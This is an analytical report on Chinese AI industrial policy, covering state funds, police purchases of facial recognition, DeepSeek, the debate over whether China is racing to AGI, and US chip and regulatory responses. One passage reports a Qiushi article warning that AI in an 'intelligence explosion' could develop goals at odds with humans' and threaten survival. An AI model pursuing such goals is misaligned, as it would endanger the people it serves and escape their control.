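Chinese officials announced far larger sums for government investment funds than the funds probably spent on AI. Acharya and Arnold found 48 government funds that seemed to focus on AI or other advanced technology, with fundraising targets of $628 billion. Chinese funds of this type had raised no more than a third of their targets, so the 48 funds would have raised at most $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of their capital each year, as an unusually quick semiconductor fund had done, they spent about $40 billion in 2018. Perhaps $2 billion to $8 billion of that would have gone to AI, and the companies that received it would have spent only a fraction on research.

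*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces money from 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of intermediaries to the companies that received it. The funds invested $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023. About 23 percent went to AI companies, or roughly $21 billion a year, several times CSET's figure. Part of the gap must come from the definition, because the paper identifies AI companies from business registrations. That method gives 1.4 million AI companies in China, while the industry ministry counted about 3,000 in 2021. Companies have a strong incentive to put "artificial intelligence" on their registrations when government funds are looking to invest in it.

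| What the figure covers | Period | Sum | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI spending, public and private | 2020 (forecast) | At least $70 billion | Jamieson |
| Fundraising targets of 48 technology funds | Late 2018 | $628 billion | Acharya and Arnold |
| Government research on AI | 2018 | $2.0–8.4 billion | Acharya and Arnold |
| Government funds' investment in AI | 2018 | $2–8 billion | Acharya and Arnold |
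| The same, with AI companies defined by registration | Yearly average, decade to 2023 | About $21 billion | Beraja and colleagues |
| Government purchases of AI | Yearly | $5.6 billion | Beraja and colleagues |

More recent estimates are larger because they mostly count data centres. In 2025 analysts at Bank of America expected Chinese capital investment in AI to reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year ($84 billion to $98 billion), with the government supplying more than half. But the four biggest American spenders invested about $410 billion in the same year, so the claim that Beijing was outspending America was harder to defend than in 2018.

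### What police data did for facial recognition

Spending totals cannot show whether the money changed anything. The best evidence on that comes from facial recognition, where the state had data that companies could not easily buy. Facial recognition software has to learn from many pictures of the same people at different angles, and Chinese police collect such pictures from street cameras. A company that wins a police contract can work with these pictures and then use them, or the software it has trained on them, in a product for shops.

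*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) measured the effect of the government data that companies gained through contracts. It compared companies whose first police contract came from a place with many cameras per person with those whose first came from a place with few. Both groups gained money, reputation and official contacts, but the first group gained more data. Comparing companies with and without government contracts would have proved little, since better companies win more contracts. This is a triple-differences design, which uses differences between periods, between companies that had and had not yet received a contract, and between "data-rich" and "data-scarce" contracts.

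"Data-intensive Innovation and the State" covers 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and 28,023 police contracts from 2013 to 2019, and counts the new software that each company registered with the industry ministry. In the three years after a data-rich contract, a company released 1.9 more commercial products than it would have with a data-scarce one, an increase of 20.2 percent on its earlier output. It also released 2.9 more products for government, an increase of 51.9 percent, so police work evidently did not crowd out commercial work.

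The study is careful, and the two groups had been releasing software at similar rates before they won their contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference. But the program that sorted products by customer was right about 72 percent of the time in tests. A count of products also gives a trivial one the same weight as a brilliant one, though the result held for major releases alone. The effect is modest for the industry as a whole. Fewer than 400 companies in the sample had a data-rich first contract, so the extra commercial products come to roughly 700 over three years.

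### Why the police bought it

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied why local police in China bought facial recognition. They used a news database to find incidents of political unrest (9,267 between 2014 and 2020, according to ScienceBlog) and matched them with police purchases in the same places. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

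Unrest and police spending might both rise for some third reason, such as a local boom. To address this, the study used the weather. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether one breaks out locally, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. Unrest attributed to the weather had a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. The purchases also seem to have worked, since weather that favoured unrest led to less of it in places that already owned more of the technology.

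The companies also benefited. Within two years of winning its first police contract from a place with recent unrest, a company was releasing about ten more products, a rise of 48.6 percent, and was three times as likely to start exporting.

Chinese police chiefs bought AI because of protests at home, not because of competition with the United States. Their purchases sped up a branch of Chinese AI that Americans then cited as a reason to hurry. Much of what looks like racing from abroad may have similar local causes.

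Beraja and colleagues also tested for distortion and found none. Police contracts that followed unrest led to at least as much commercial software as other police contracts, and facial-recognition companies without contracts did not suffer. But both tests covered only facial recognition, so they could not detect whether engineers who were improving cameras in 2018 might otherwise have worked on language. That distortion would have mattered most for later AI development. Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as small inventions that apply a frontier technology, and they do not claim that repression is the main source of Chinese innovation in AI.

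### Government funds as investors

Government and private funds in China made mostly similar investments, which suggests that Beijing's priorities did not redirect capital on a large scale. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds put 23 percent of their money into AI companies, compared with 21 percent for private venture funds under the same broad definition. Four of their top five sectors were also the same.

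Government and private funds chose different companies. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces. Government funds are more evenly spread, partly because many have instructions to invest locally, and they backed companies that had produced less software. Those companies then grew faster than the privately backed ones. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that their software output had grown by 500 percent by 2023. Their low starting point makes this figure sound more impressive than it is, since a company with one product needs only five more to grow by 500 percent. The privately backed companies were still ahead in total output.

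The government also invested first in 71 percent of the 4,115 AI companies that had both government and private investors. One proposed explanation is that private investors learn from a government stake where policy is heading. But government funds prefer companies with thinner records, which are likely to be younger, so they would usually invest first even if private investors weren't following them. CSET worried about the opposite effect, that so much public money would push up prices and drive good private investors away. The order of investments doesn't show whether public money attracted private investors or deterred them, and SCCEI concludes that it "remains unclear" whether the innovation was worth the money.

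### Cameras, empty data centres and price wars

Critics who say state priority distorted Chinese AI usually argue that official demand for surveillance shifted work towards image recognition and away from language before 2022. The argument has some merit. Police forces gave companies contracts for facial recognition, the industry ministry set targets for it, and in 2018 Chinese companies took several of the top places in the American standards agency's tests of it. When OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that led to ChatGPT, in 2020, no Chinese company had a language model as good.

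But computer vision was popular everywhere. Beraja and colleagues cite a count in which it made up almost a third of the AI papers on the main preprint server in 2020. Most of the American industry had not prioritized large language models either. The Chinese state also funded some language research. In 2021 the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. It never became a widely used product, but researchers who had worked on the project went on to lead Zhipu and Moonshot. Some of the camera companies also moved into language models. A 2024 ranking by the market-research firm IDC listed SenseTime, which made its name in facial recognition, as China's second-largest seller of large language models. Police demand probably delayed China's progress in language somewhat, but it is unlikely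 to explain most of the gap.

Data centres are a clearer case of waste. After ChatGPT, local governments and state-owned companies rushed to build them, often without customers. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that developers had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and that by some Chinese accounts up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity stood unused. Officials in every province wanted data centres for much the same reason they had wanted AI plans in 2017. They compete with one another over local growth, and a building counts towards it even when it is empty. Acharya and Arnold had warned in 2019 that government funds often ended up in industrial parks. The effect on the pace of AI development is less obvious, because idle chips are unavailable to good laboratories, but spare capacity is also cheap to rent once someone has a use for it.

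The price wars were ordinary competition, although people often mention them together with the data centres. In May 2024 DeepSeek, a private company, offered a new model at a very low price. Within weeks Alibaba had cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent and Baidu had made two of its own free. The cuts hurt profits and may have left smaller companies with less to spend on research, but they also made AI available to more people.

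### The language models and DeepSeek

China was not ready for the largest change in AI since 2017, which suggests that state priority was not driving its AI development. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Baidu, the national-team company with the most experience in language, presented its response, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 with recorded demonstrations, and its shares fell that day.

The state then slowed the release of chatbots. Regulators required companies to keep generated text in line with "core socialist values" and to get approval before offering chatbots to the public. Ernie Bot opened to everyone only at the end of August, after five months in which most people could not use it. Officials had approved 117 generative models by April 2024, so the rules did not stop the industry.

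DeepSeek was not part of the 2017 plan, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not on the national team. Liang, an engineer from Zhejiang University, had co-founded High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares. The fund bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its own research before the American chip controls began. In 2023 Liang used its profits and machines to start DeepSeek, with the stated aim of building AGI. He told the Chinese business site 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been his problem. Official attention came late: on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang sought comments on the government's annual report.

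Defenders of Chinese industrial policy can reasonably reply that Liang did not have to build everything himself. Chinese universities trained his staff, and he told 36Kr that nobody who worked on his V2 model had come back from abroad. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and the state built most of the grid that delivers it. Zhipu began at Tsinghua, a public university. On this view, the government helped provide the trained workers and electricity that AI companies needed, and it does not matter much that it failed to predict which company would succeed.

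The argument about talent seems right, but the 2017 plan deserves little credit for that talent. Students who entered the first 35 AI degree programmes in 2019 graduated in 2023, and DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, so most of the people who built it must have chosen their subjects before those programmes existed. They came out of computer science and mathematics departments that China had been improving for decades. The government also built power stations for factories and cities, not for AI. The Chinese state helped the development of Chinese language models a great deal, but mostly through things it did for other reasons and would have done without a rival in AI. The AI Plus initiative of 2025, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, began after the models had been released.

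### The targets for 2020 and 2025

China has easily beaten the plan's output targets, according to its own figures. The industry ministry reported a core AI industry of more than 400 billion yuan in 2021, four years ahead of the target, and more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, above the target for 2030.

The figures are too high to take at face value. If the industry produced about 15 billion yuan in 2017, according to the estimate Ding used, then it grew more than 25-fold in four years. Some of that growth is real, but some is surely existing business relabelled as AI. Pudong, a single district of Shanghai, reported around 91 billion yuan for its AI-related industries at the end of 2020, three-fifths of that year's national target of 150 billion for the core AI industry.

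The industry ministry's technical targets for 2020 allow a better test. Chinese companies comfortably met the target for facial recognition, at least in good conditions, but only partly met the one for chips. Huawei's Ascend 910, released in 2019, could perform 256 trillion calculations a second, twice what the ministry had asked for. But it used up to 310 watts, or about one watt for every 0.8 trillion calculations a second, just short of the efficiency goal. A Taiwanese company manufactured the chip, and the target did not specify who should make the chips.

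Whether China met the State Council's broader goals is a matter of judgement. It was supposed to match the most advanced countries by 2020, and it did so in facial recognition but not in language models. The 2025 goal was to lead the world in some technologies and applications, which China had probably achieved by then in open-weight models and surveillance. China also met the 2025 deadline for initial AI laws, with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on deepfakes and generative AI in 2023, though it had passed no general AI law.

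The plan's goal of major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 is the hardest to describe as met. DeepSeek and others have published improvements in how to train and run models cheaply, but they built on the transformer and on reasoning methods that American companies had shown to work. MacroPolo says China has made substantial progress since 2017 in commercial applications, patents and talent, but still has trouble with fundamental research and advanced chips, two weaknesses the plan's drafters had admitted.

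## Is China trying to build human-level AI first?

Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and some are raising money for it. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build it, and very little that anyone in China expects to build it first. Americans who describe a race to AGI often don't distinguish between the companies and the government.

### What would count as evidence

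A government that wanted AGI before anyone else would probably leave some of these traces:

- **Stated goals.** Leaders would name AGI as an aim, perhaps with a date, as they did with output targets in 2017.
- **Compute.** Officials would gather scarce chips into one project, or a few.
- **Spending.** The state would pay for training runs that private investors would not fund.
- **Secrecy.** Laboratories would stop publishing their methods and their models.
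- **Companies' behaviour.** Firms would put AGI ahead of products that earn money sooner.

Stated goals are the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because officials can leave a real goal out of a public plan or include one they care little about. Compute is harder to fake or hide, since a large data centre needs land, power lines and many chips. But a country can be in the race without its government pooling compute. The American government has not pooled its companies' chips, and OpenAI is plainly trying to build AGI anyway.

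### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

China's most detailed national AI policy since 2017 is the AI Plus initiative. Premier Li Qiang introduced the name in March 2024, on the model of "Internet Plus", and the State Council issued its instructions in August 2025. A summary in Meta-Guide's *China’s accelerated rise in AI power and global competition* gives the targets:

- By 2027, more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user).
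- By 2030, more than 90 percent adoption, with the "intelligent economy" as a major source of growth.
- By 2035, a fully "intelligent" economy and society.

It is unclear how to measure the first two, since a phone with a voice assistant might count as a smart device. But all three are about the use of AI, and none concerns how capable China's best model should be or whether it should beat America's. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the initiative, and considers economic growth and the ageing population its most urgent concerns. In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's top economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which many countries came to share.

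The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Transformer reads as a sign that China has not committed to any one approach. The plan uses much stronger language about chips. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that it calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, above all in semiconductors. He also described "embodied AI", which controls robots and other machines, as a major priority in the plan and a key target for a new $138 billion national venture-capital fund.

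The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, adds another difficulty because it is ambiguous. *Tongyong* means something like "for general use", so "general-purpose AI" is a more literal translation. An official who supports it may want adaptable software, not necessarily a machine that matches humans. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI, which could have meant either.

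ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that the innocent reading of *tongyong* AI was safe in 2017 but is hard to sustain now. The Five-Year Plan lists *tongyong* AI separately from general-purpose large models, the kind behind today's chatbots, so its drafters must have meant something else by it. This is a good argument, even though Chinese plans can be repetitive. It suggests that Chinese planners have something beyond current models in mind, but does not show how far beyond or whether they are in a hurry.

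### The case that there is no such race

The best-known statement of this case is *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk. He disputes the specific claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and intends to use it to gain lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He worries that it could come true anyway if Americans act on it and convince Beijing that it has to race.

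*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as calling it plausible that the leader could at some point make its advantage permanent. But he complains that Americans have attributed this belief to China without much evidence.

People who profit from promoting a claim may still be right, so the argument needs support from what China does. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years, and that AI Plus fits how it saw the technology six years ago. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute. Chan told the House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He thinks China is racing instead to make models efficient, get people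 to use them, and build them into physical products.

Graham Webster, who helped translate the 2017 plan and is now at Stanford, also sees a cultural difference. He says Americans tell a heroic story about AGI, in which one laboratory makes a breakthrough that begins a new era, and that this story is absent from most Chinese discussion. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German institute MERICS, agrees that the American pursuit of superintelligence is "messianic", but she says the same of Xi Jinping's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems.

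The clearest evidence against a race is the lack of secrecy. Many Chinese companies publish their best models along with detailed technical reports, which would be strange if their government expected the first AGI to bring world domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. But a company that is behind gives away less by publishing than the leader would, so Chinese companies might stop publishing if China took the lead.

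At first sight, spending also fits the no-race view. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Chan.

These specialists know China well, but their agreement is less independent than it looks. Transformer quotes Sheehan, Webster and Chan in an article based largely on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

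### What the companies want

DeepSeek has described AGI as its purpose since 2023. Alibaba is a more surprising case because it is a huge company with a retail business to run. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Amadori and colleagues. In September 2025, Wu told Alibaba's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. His speech drew the attention of Americans who had been told that Chinese executives did not talk this way.

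The plans became more concrete in 2026. In June, Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in developing AGI. Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of a share listing in China on its own AGI work. Chief executives know that talk of AGI attracts investors and staff, so these plans deserve the same scepticism as Altman's 2017 sales pitch. But hiring on that scale is expensive, which makes the ambition easier to believe.

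The Wire China calls it a misconception that Beijing's focus on deployment means China is not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. The argument seems sound, since a government can want both AI in hospitals and AGI, and the officials who wrote AI Plus, a policy on adoption, had no particular reason to discuss AGI. AGI's absence from the policy is therefore weaker evidence that there is no race than proponents of that view claim.

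Chinese researchers do not all mean the same thing by AGI. The dominant view in Silicon Valley is that developers will reach it by training ever larger language models on ever more chips. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts this. He and Andrew Yao, the only winner in China of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. If they are right, some of what Americans classify as industrial policy for robots is also research towards AGI.

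More and more Chinese scientists share the American interest in AI that improves itself. South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) describes Chinese developers trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. But ChinaTalk says they generally do not expect a rapid software-only explosion, in which AI builds better AI in a loop. The argument for a decisive strategic advantage depends heavily on that loop. Someone who expects slower improvement can badly want AGI without believing that arriving a few months late would be a disaster.

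The people running Chinese laboratories generally don't expect to build human-level AI first. In January 2026 several of them spoke at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing that Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua University. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought China could catch up in three to five years.

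### Choice or shortage?

Lin also estimated that American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times as large as China's. Laboratories with so few chips have to use them for current projects. Chan blames the gap on American export controls, weaker domestic chips and a shortage of capital. He adds that if only compute and a race to AGI mattered, the United States would have the decisive advantage.

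Modest spending is weaker evidence of a Chinese laboratory's goals when it cannot buy the chips it needs, because it will spend less on them whatever it wants to build. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories in their position. The same laboratories might behave much more like OpenAI if they had its chips, as DeepSeek's plan to double in size suggests.

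Yao gives another reason in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), saying that Chinese researchers prefer safer problems. According to him, they are confident that they can reproduce a method within months once someone has shown it works, but few want to spend years on an idea that might fail. Researchers who work this way could follow the Americans to AGI without trying to get there first.

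A shortage of chips explains the companies' behavior much better than the government's. If Beijing wanted to build AGI first and had too few chips, it would have even more reason to pool them. Instead, China's chips are spread across many companies, and more companies keep entering the field. Osawa writes in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that three prominent companies from other parts of the technology industry have started developing language models, and compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash doing so from scratch.

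The Chinese state can concentrate its efforts when it wants to. Chan compares its programme for a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project. Domestic chips would help with AGI, but they have many other uses, and American export controls are reason enough to want them. In February 2026 Xi told entrepreneurs and researchers at a technology park in Beijing that China should make full use of its ability to pool resources for major undertakings. The city gives companies there free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Enikos.gr's *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of a New York Times report. That is useful to a start-up but tiny beside Alibaba's budget. According to the same report, China's leaders put practical applications ahead of AGI.

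None of this rules out a secret project. But a large one would need chips that China's best laboratories say they cannot get, and would have to hire from the same small pool of experts without their colleagues noticing. A small one would be easier to hide but probably couldn't beat the American companies.

### The second half of 2026

Chinese officials began describing AI in more dramatic terms during 2026. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called it the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). This is much closer to how American officials talk than anything in AI Plus. Still, Chen's job is to think about foreign adversaries, and he was writing about AI in general. Some engineers at Chinese laboratories told Mint that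 an existential threat seemed remote because they were still months or more behind.

Chinese references to "super intelligence" after 22 September are weak evidence of China's aims, because they may only reflect politeness about an American choice of words. On that day Donald Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications. After his summit with Xi that week, he wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*.

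In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports Sheehan's view that this is the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that the article may express the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst". Even so, the article makes it harder to argue that China's political elite regards superintelligence as an American fantasy. It does not show whether officials who believe in the danger would race or hold back.

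The companies have become bolder too. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Yao calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese AI companies now seem to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

China's central government may also put money into DeepSeek, a laboratory whose stated purpose is AGI. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) reports that China's national semiconductor fund was negotiating in May to lead a financing round for the company. The deal would be the fund's first public investment in a Chinese language-model company.

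This evidence changes the picture a good deal for Chinese companies but only a little for the government. It is no longer credible to say that nobody in China is racing towards AGI. But harsher rhetoric and one possible investment are much weaker signs of a government race than pooled compute, a deadline or a retreat into secrecy would be. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case against the idea of a Chinese state bent on superintelligence and world domination still holds, but the looser claim that people often take from it, that China has no interest in AGI, does not.

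### If diffusion decides the outcome

If Beijing does care more about adoption than about AGI, it may have chosen the more important goal. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it most widely, even if another country invented it. He says the benefits take decades to arrive because so many other industries have to adapt. For these technologies, he rejects the common view that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits.

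Ding's clearest case is the late nineteenth century. Germany led the world in chemicals, the most impressive new science-based industry of the time. But the United States became the leading economic power, and Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. The United States had a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers who could put the new methods to work, even though it did not have the best scientists. A century later Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy.

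On this view, winning in AI means having higher productivity across the whole economy for a generation. There is no finish line, and a country can do well without its rival doing badly. The writer Dan Wang takes a similar view in a letter that the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes. He prefers to talk about winning "the AI future", which includes good models but also power stations, factories, and companies that know how to use AI. He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American breakthrough, so the United States would be unable to keep a monopoly on superintelligence, just as it was with the atomic bomb.

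China emphasizes diffusion but may not be good at it. In a 2023 article, Ding argued that observers overrate China's technological power because they judge it by the country's capacity to innovate, which is well ahead of its capacity to spread new technology. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* questions whether China has an advantage in diffusion even now, since surveys of AI adoption in the two countries give conflicting results depending on who is surveyed and what is measured.

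Diffusion can also become a race. Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, recommends in *China's AI Strategy* that China use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI early in the competition. He contrasts this practical approach with an American quest for "the singularity", but he is just as eager for China to get ahead. A country whose hospitals and tax offices rely on one supplier's models may be slow to switch, so the American and Chinese governments both have some reason to hurry.

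The main weakness in applying Ding's argument to AI is that machine tools could not design better machine tools. An AI that builds its own successors might keep its owner ahead, and might also do much of the work of fitting itself into factories and offices. Wang allows for this when he says a decisive advantage would have to be decisive immediately. Nobody has seen a general-purpose technology behave this way, so we can't tell from the historical cases whether AI will.

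## How has fear of China changed American AI policy and spending?

Fear of China has changed American policy most in the rules on investment, chips and trade, where the government has sometimes acted against the wishes of very large American companies. Its effect on domestic AI regulation is harder to isolate, because the companies that cite China had other reasons to want fewer rules. Public spending on AI has also risen, but it is still a tiny fraction of what technology companies spend.

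### Investment screening and the Schmidt commission

In August 2018 Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act as part of that year's defence bill. Until then, the government committee that reviews foreign takeovers could generally intervene only when a foreigner would gain control of an American business. The new law extended the committee's powers to some minority stakes in companies with critical technologies, for example where the investor would get a board seat or see technical secrets. The law applies to investors from any country, but its Senate sponsor, John Cornyn, argued for it by accusing China of using investment as a weapon. There was some basis for this worry, as Elsa Kania had in 2017 listed buying foreign companies among China's methods for closing its gaps in AI.

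The same defence bill created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. In 2021 the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, the commission asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, tighter export controls on chip-making equipment, and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google sat on the commission, and all four companies sell computing to the government.

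Washington adopted the export controls but never provided the research money. The commission wanted funding for civilian AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. In May 2024, when the government was spending about $2 billion, a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer asked for the same $32 billion.

### Chip factories and a "Manhattan Project"

Congress gave more money to chip factories. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion for manufacturing, and created a 25 percent tax credit. The White House promised the act would lower costs, create jobs, strengthen supply chains and "counter China". Companies that took the money had to agree not to expand advanced chip-making in China for ten years.

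Congress also had reasons besides China to pass the law. A chip shortage during the pandemic had halted production at American car plants, and members of Congress wanted chip factories in their states. The country also depended on Taiwan for its best chips, though that worried people mainly because China might attack the island. Without a hostile China, Congress might still have paid for some factories, but probably not on this scale.

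Two months later the Biden administration imposed the chip controls, which it would have had no reason to do without China. Amadori and colleagues quote an Axios account of private conversations with Biden's senior officials. The officials had concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but the reporters concluded that the officials calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Those are the reporters' words, not an official's, but they fit what the administration did, since its strictest AI rules were those on exports.

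In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, urged lawmakers as its leading recommendation to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies the highest priority rating for national defence. The commission offered little evidence that China had a comparable programme.

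Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, promoted the idea in the press. He also advised Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces. He had co-founded the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings technology investors and lawmakers together to counter Chinese influence, and he later joined the State Department under Trump. Helberg may well have believed in the project, but companies like Palantir would have been natural contractors for it.

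Congress did not set up the programme. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI to make discoveries in fields such as energy and materials. The mission is a substantial research programme, but it does not aim to build AGI.

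### From Biden's order to Trump's

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. He had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal it. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal, which gave the administration a better argument for the decision. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 showed Trump was right, because Biden's order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

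The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed to remove regulations, build data centres faster, discourage state AI laws, and buy more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. The plan also reflected a different idea of winning. Several of Biden's advisers had thought that AGI might be close and that whoever built it first would dominate. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips abroad rather than withhold them. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

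The companies are split in the same way. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip exports, and Nvidia cites American leadership as a reason to permit them.

By the spring of 2026 the administration was drafting a milder version of the order it had revoked. Anthropic's new Mythos model, which the company said could exploit software flaws at an unprecedented pace, had alarmed banks and officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) reports that under the draft, developers would voluntarily give the government their most capable models 14 to 90 days before release, and agencies would check them for threats to banks, utilities and other critical systems.

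Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours before. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*. The White House had other reasons to postpone. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Sacks had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Officials and others told Nextgov that several chief executives could not come, according to *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Some companies also disputed the timing and wanted a review of about 14 days instead of 90, Gold and Holmes (2026) reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI*.

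Trump signed an order on 2 June, twelve days late. It lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, as Cameron (2026) explains in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Fortune (2026) found it unclear how much the text differed from the one he had rejected. If the lobbying changed anything, it was probably the maximum review length. This is the best recent example of a president citing China to delay a safety measure, but the delay was short, and fear of cyberattacks was enough to get the order signed.

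### Public and private money

Federal AI budgets have risen substantially, but the increase is small compared with private investment. The civilian figures below come from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, and the Pentagon figures are budget requests. The companies included are Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

| Year | Federal civilian AI research | Pentagon AI request | Four companies' capital spending |
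|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $1.5 billion | About $0.8 billion | About $130 billion |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion (request) | $1.8 billion | $246 billion |
| 2026 | No comparable figure | $13.4 billion (autonomous systems) | $725 billion (planned) |

In 2021 the two public sums came to less than two cents for every dollar of the companies' capital spending. In 2024, after the Pentagon's AI request had more than doubled, they came to about one and a half cents. The 2026 request is much larger because it covers autonomous systems in general, and most of it would pay for drones. It still comes to less than two cents for every dollar the four companies planned to spend.

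These comparisons are rough. The companies' totals include warehouses and foreign data centres, while the Pentagon's exclude secret programmes and some AI inside larger weapons projects. Bloomberg Government's count of $5 billion for fiscal 2020 suggests that the military figure can change several-fold depending on the definition used. Even if the true public total were five times as large, it would still be less than a tenth of the private one.

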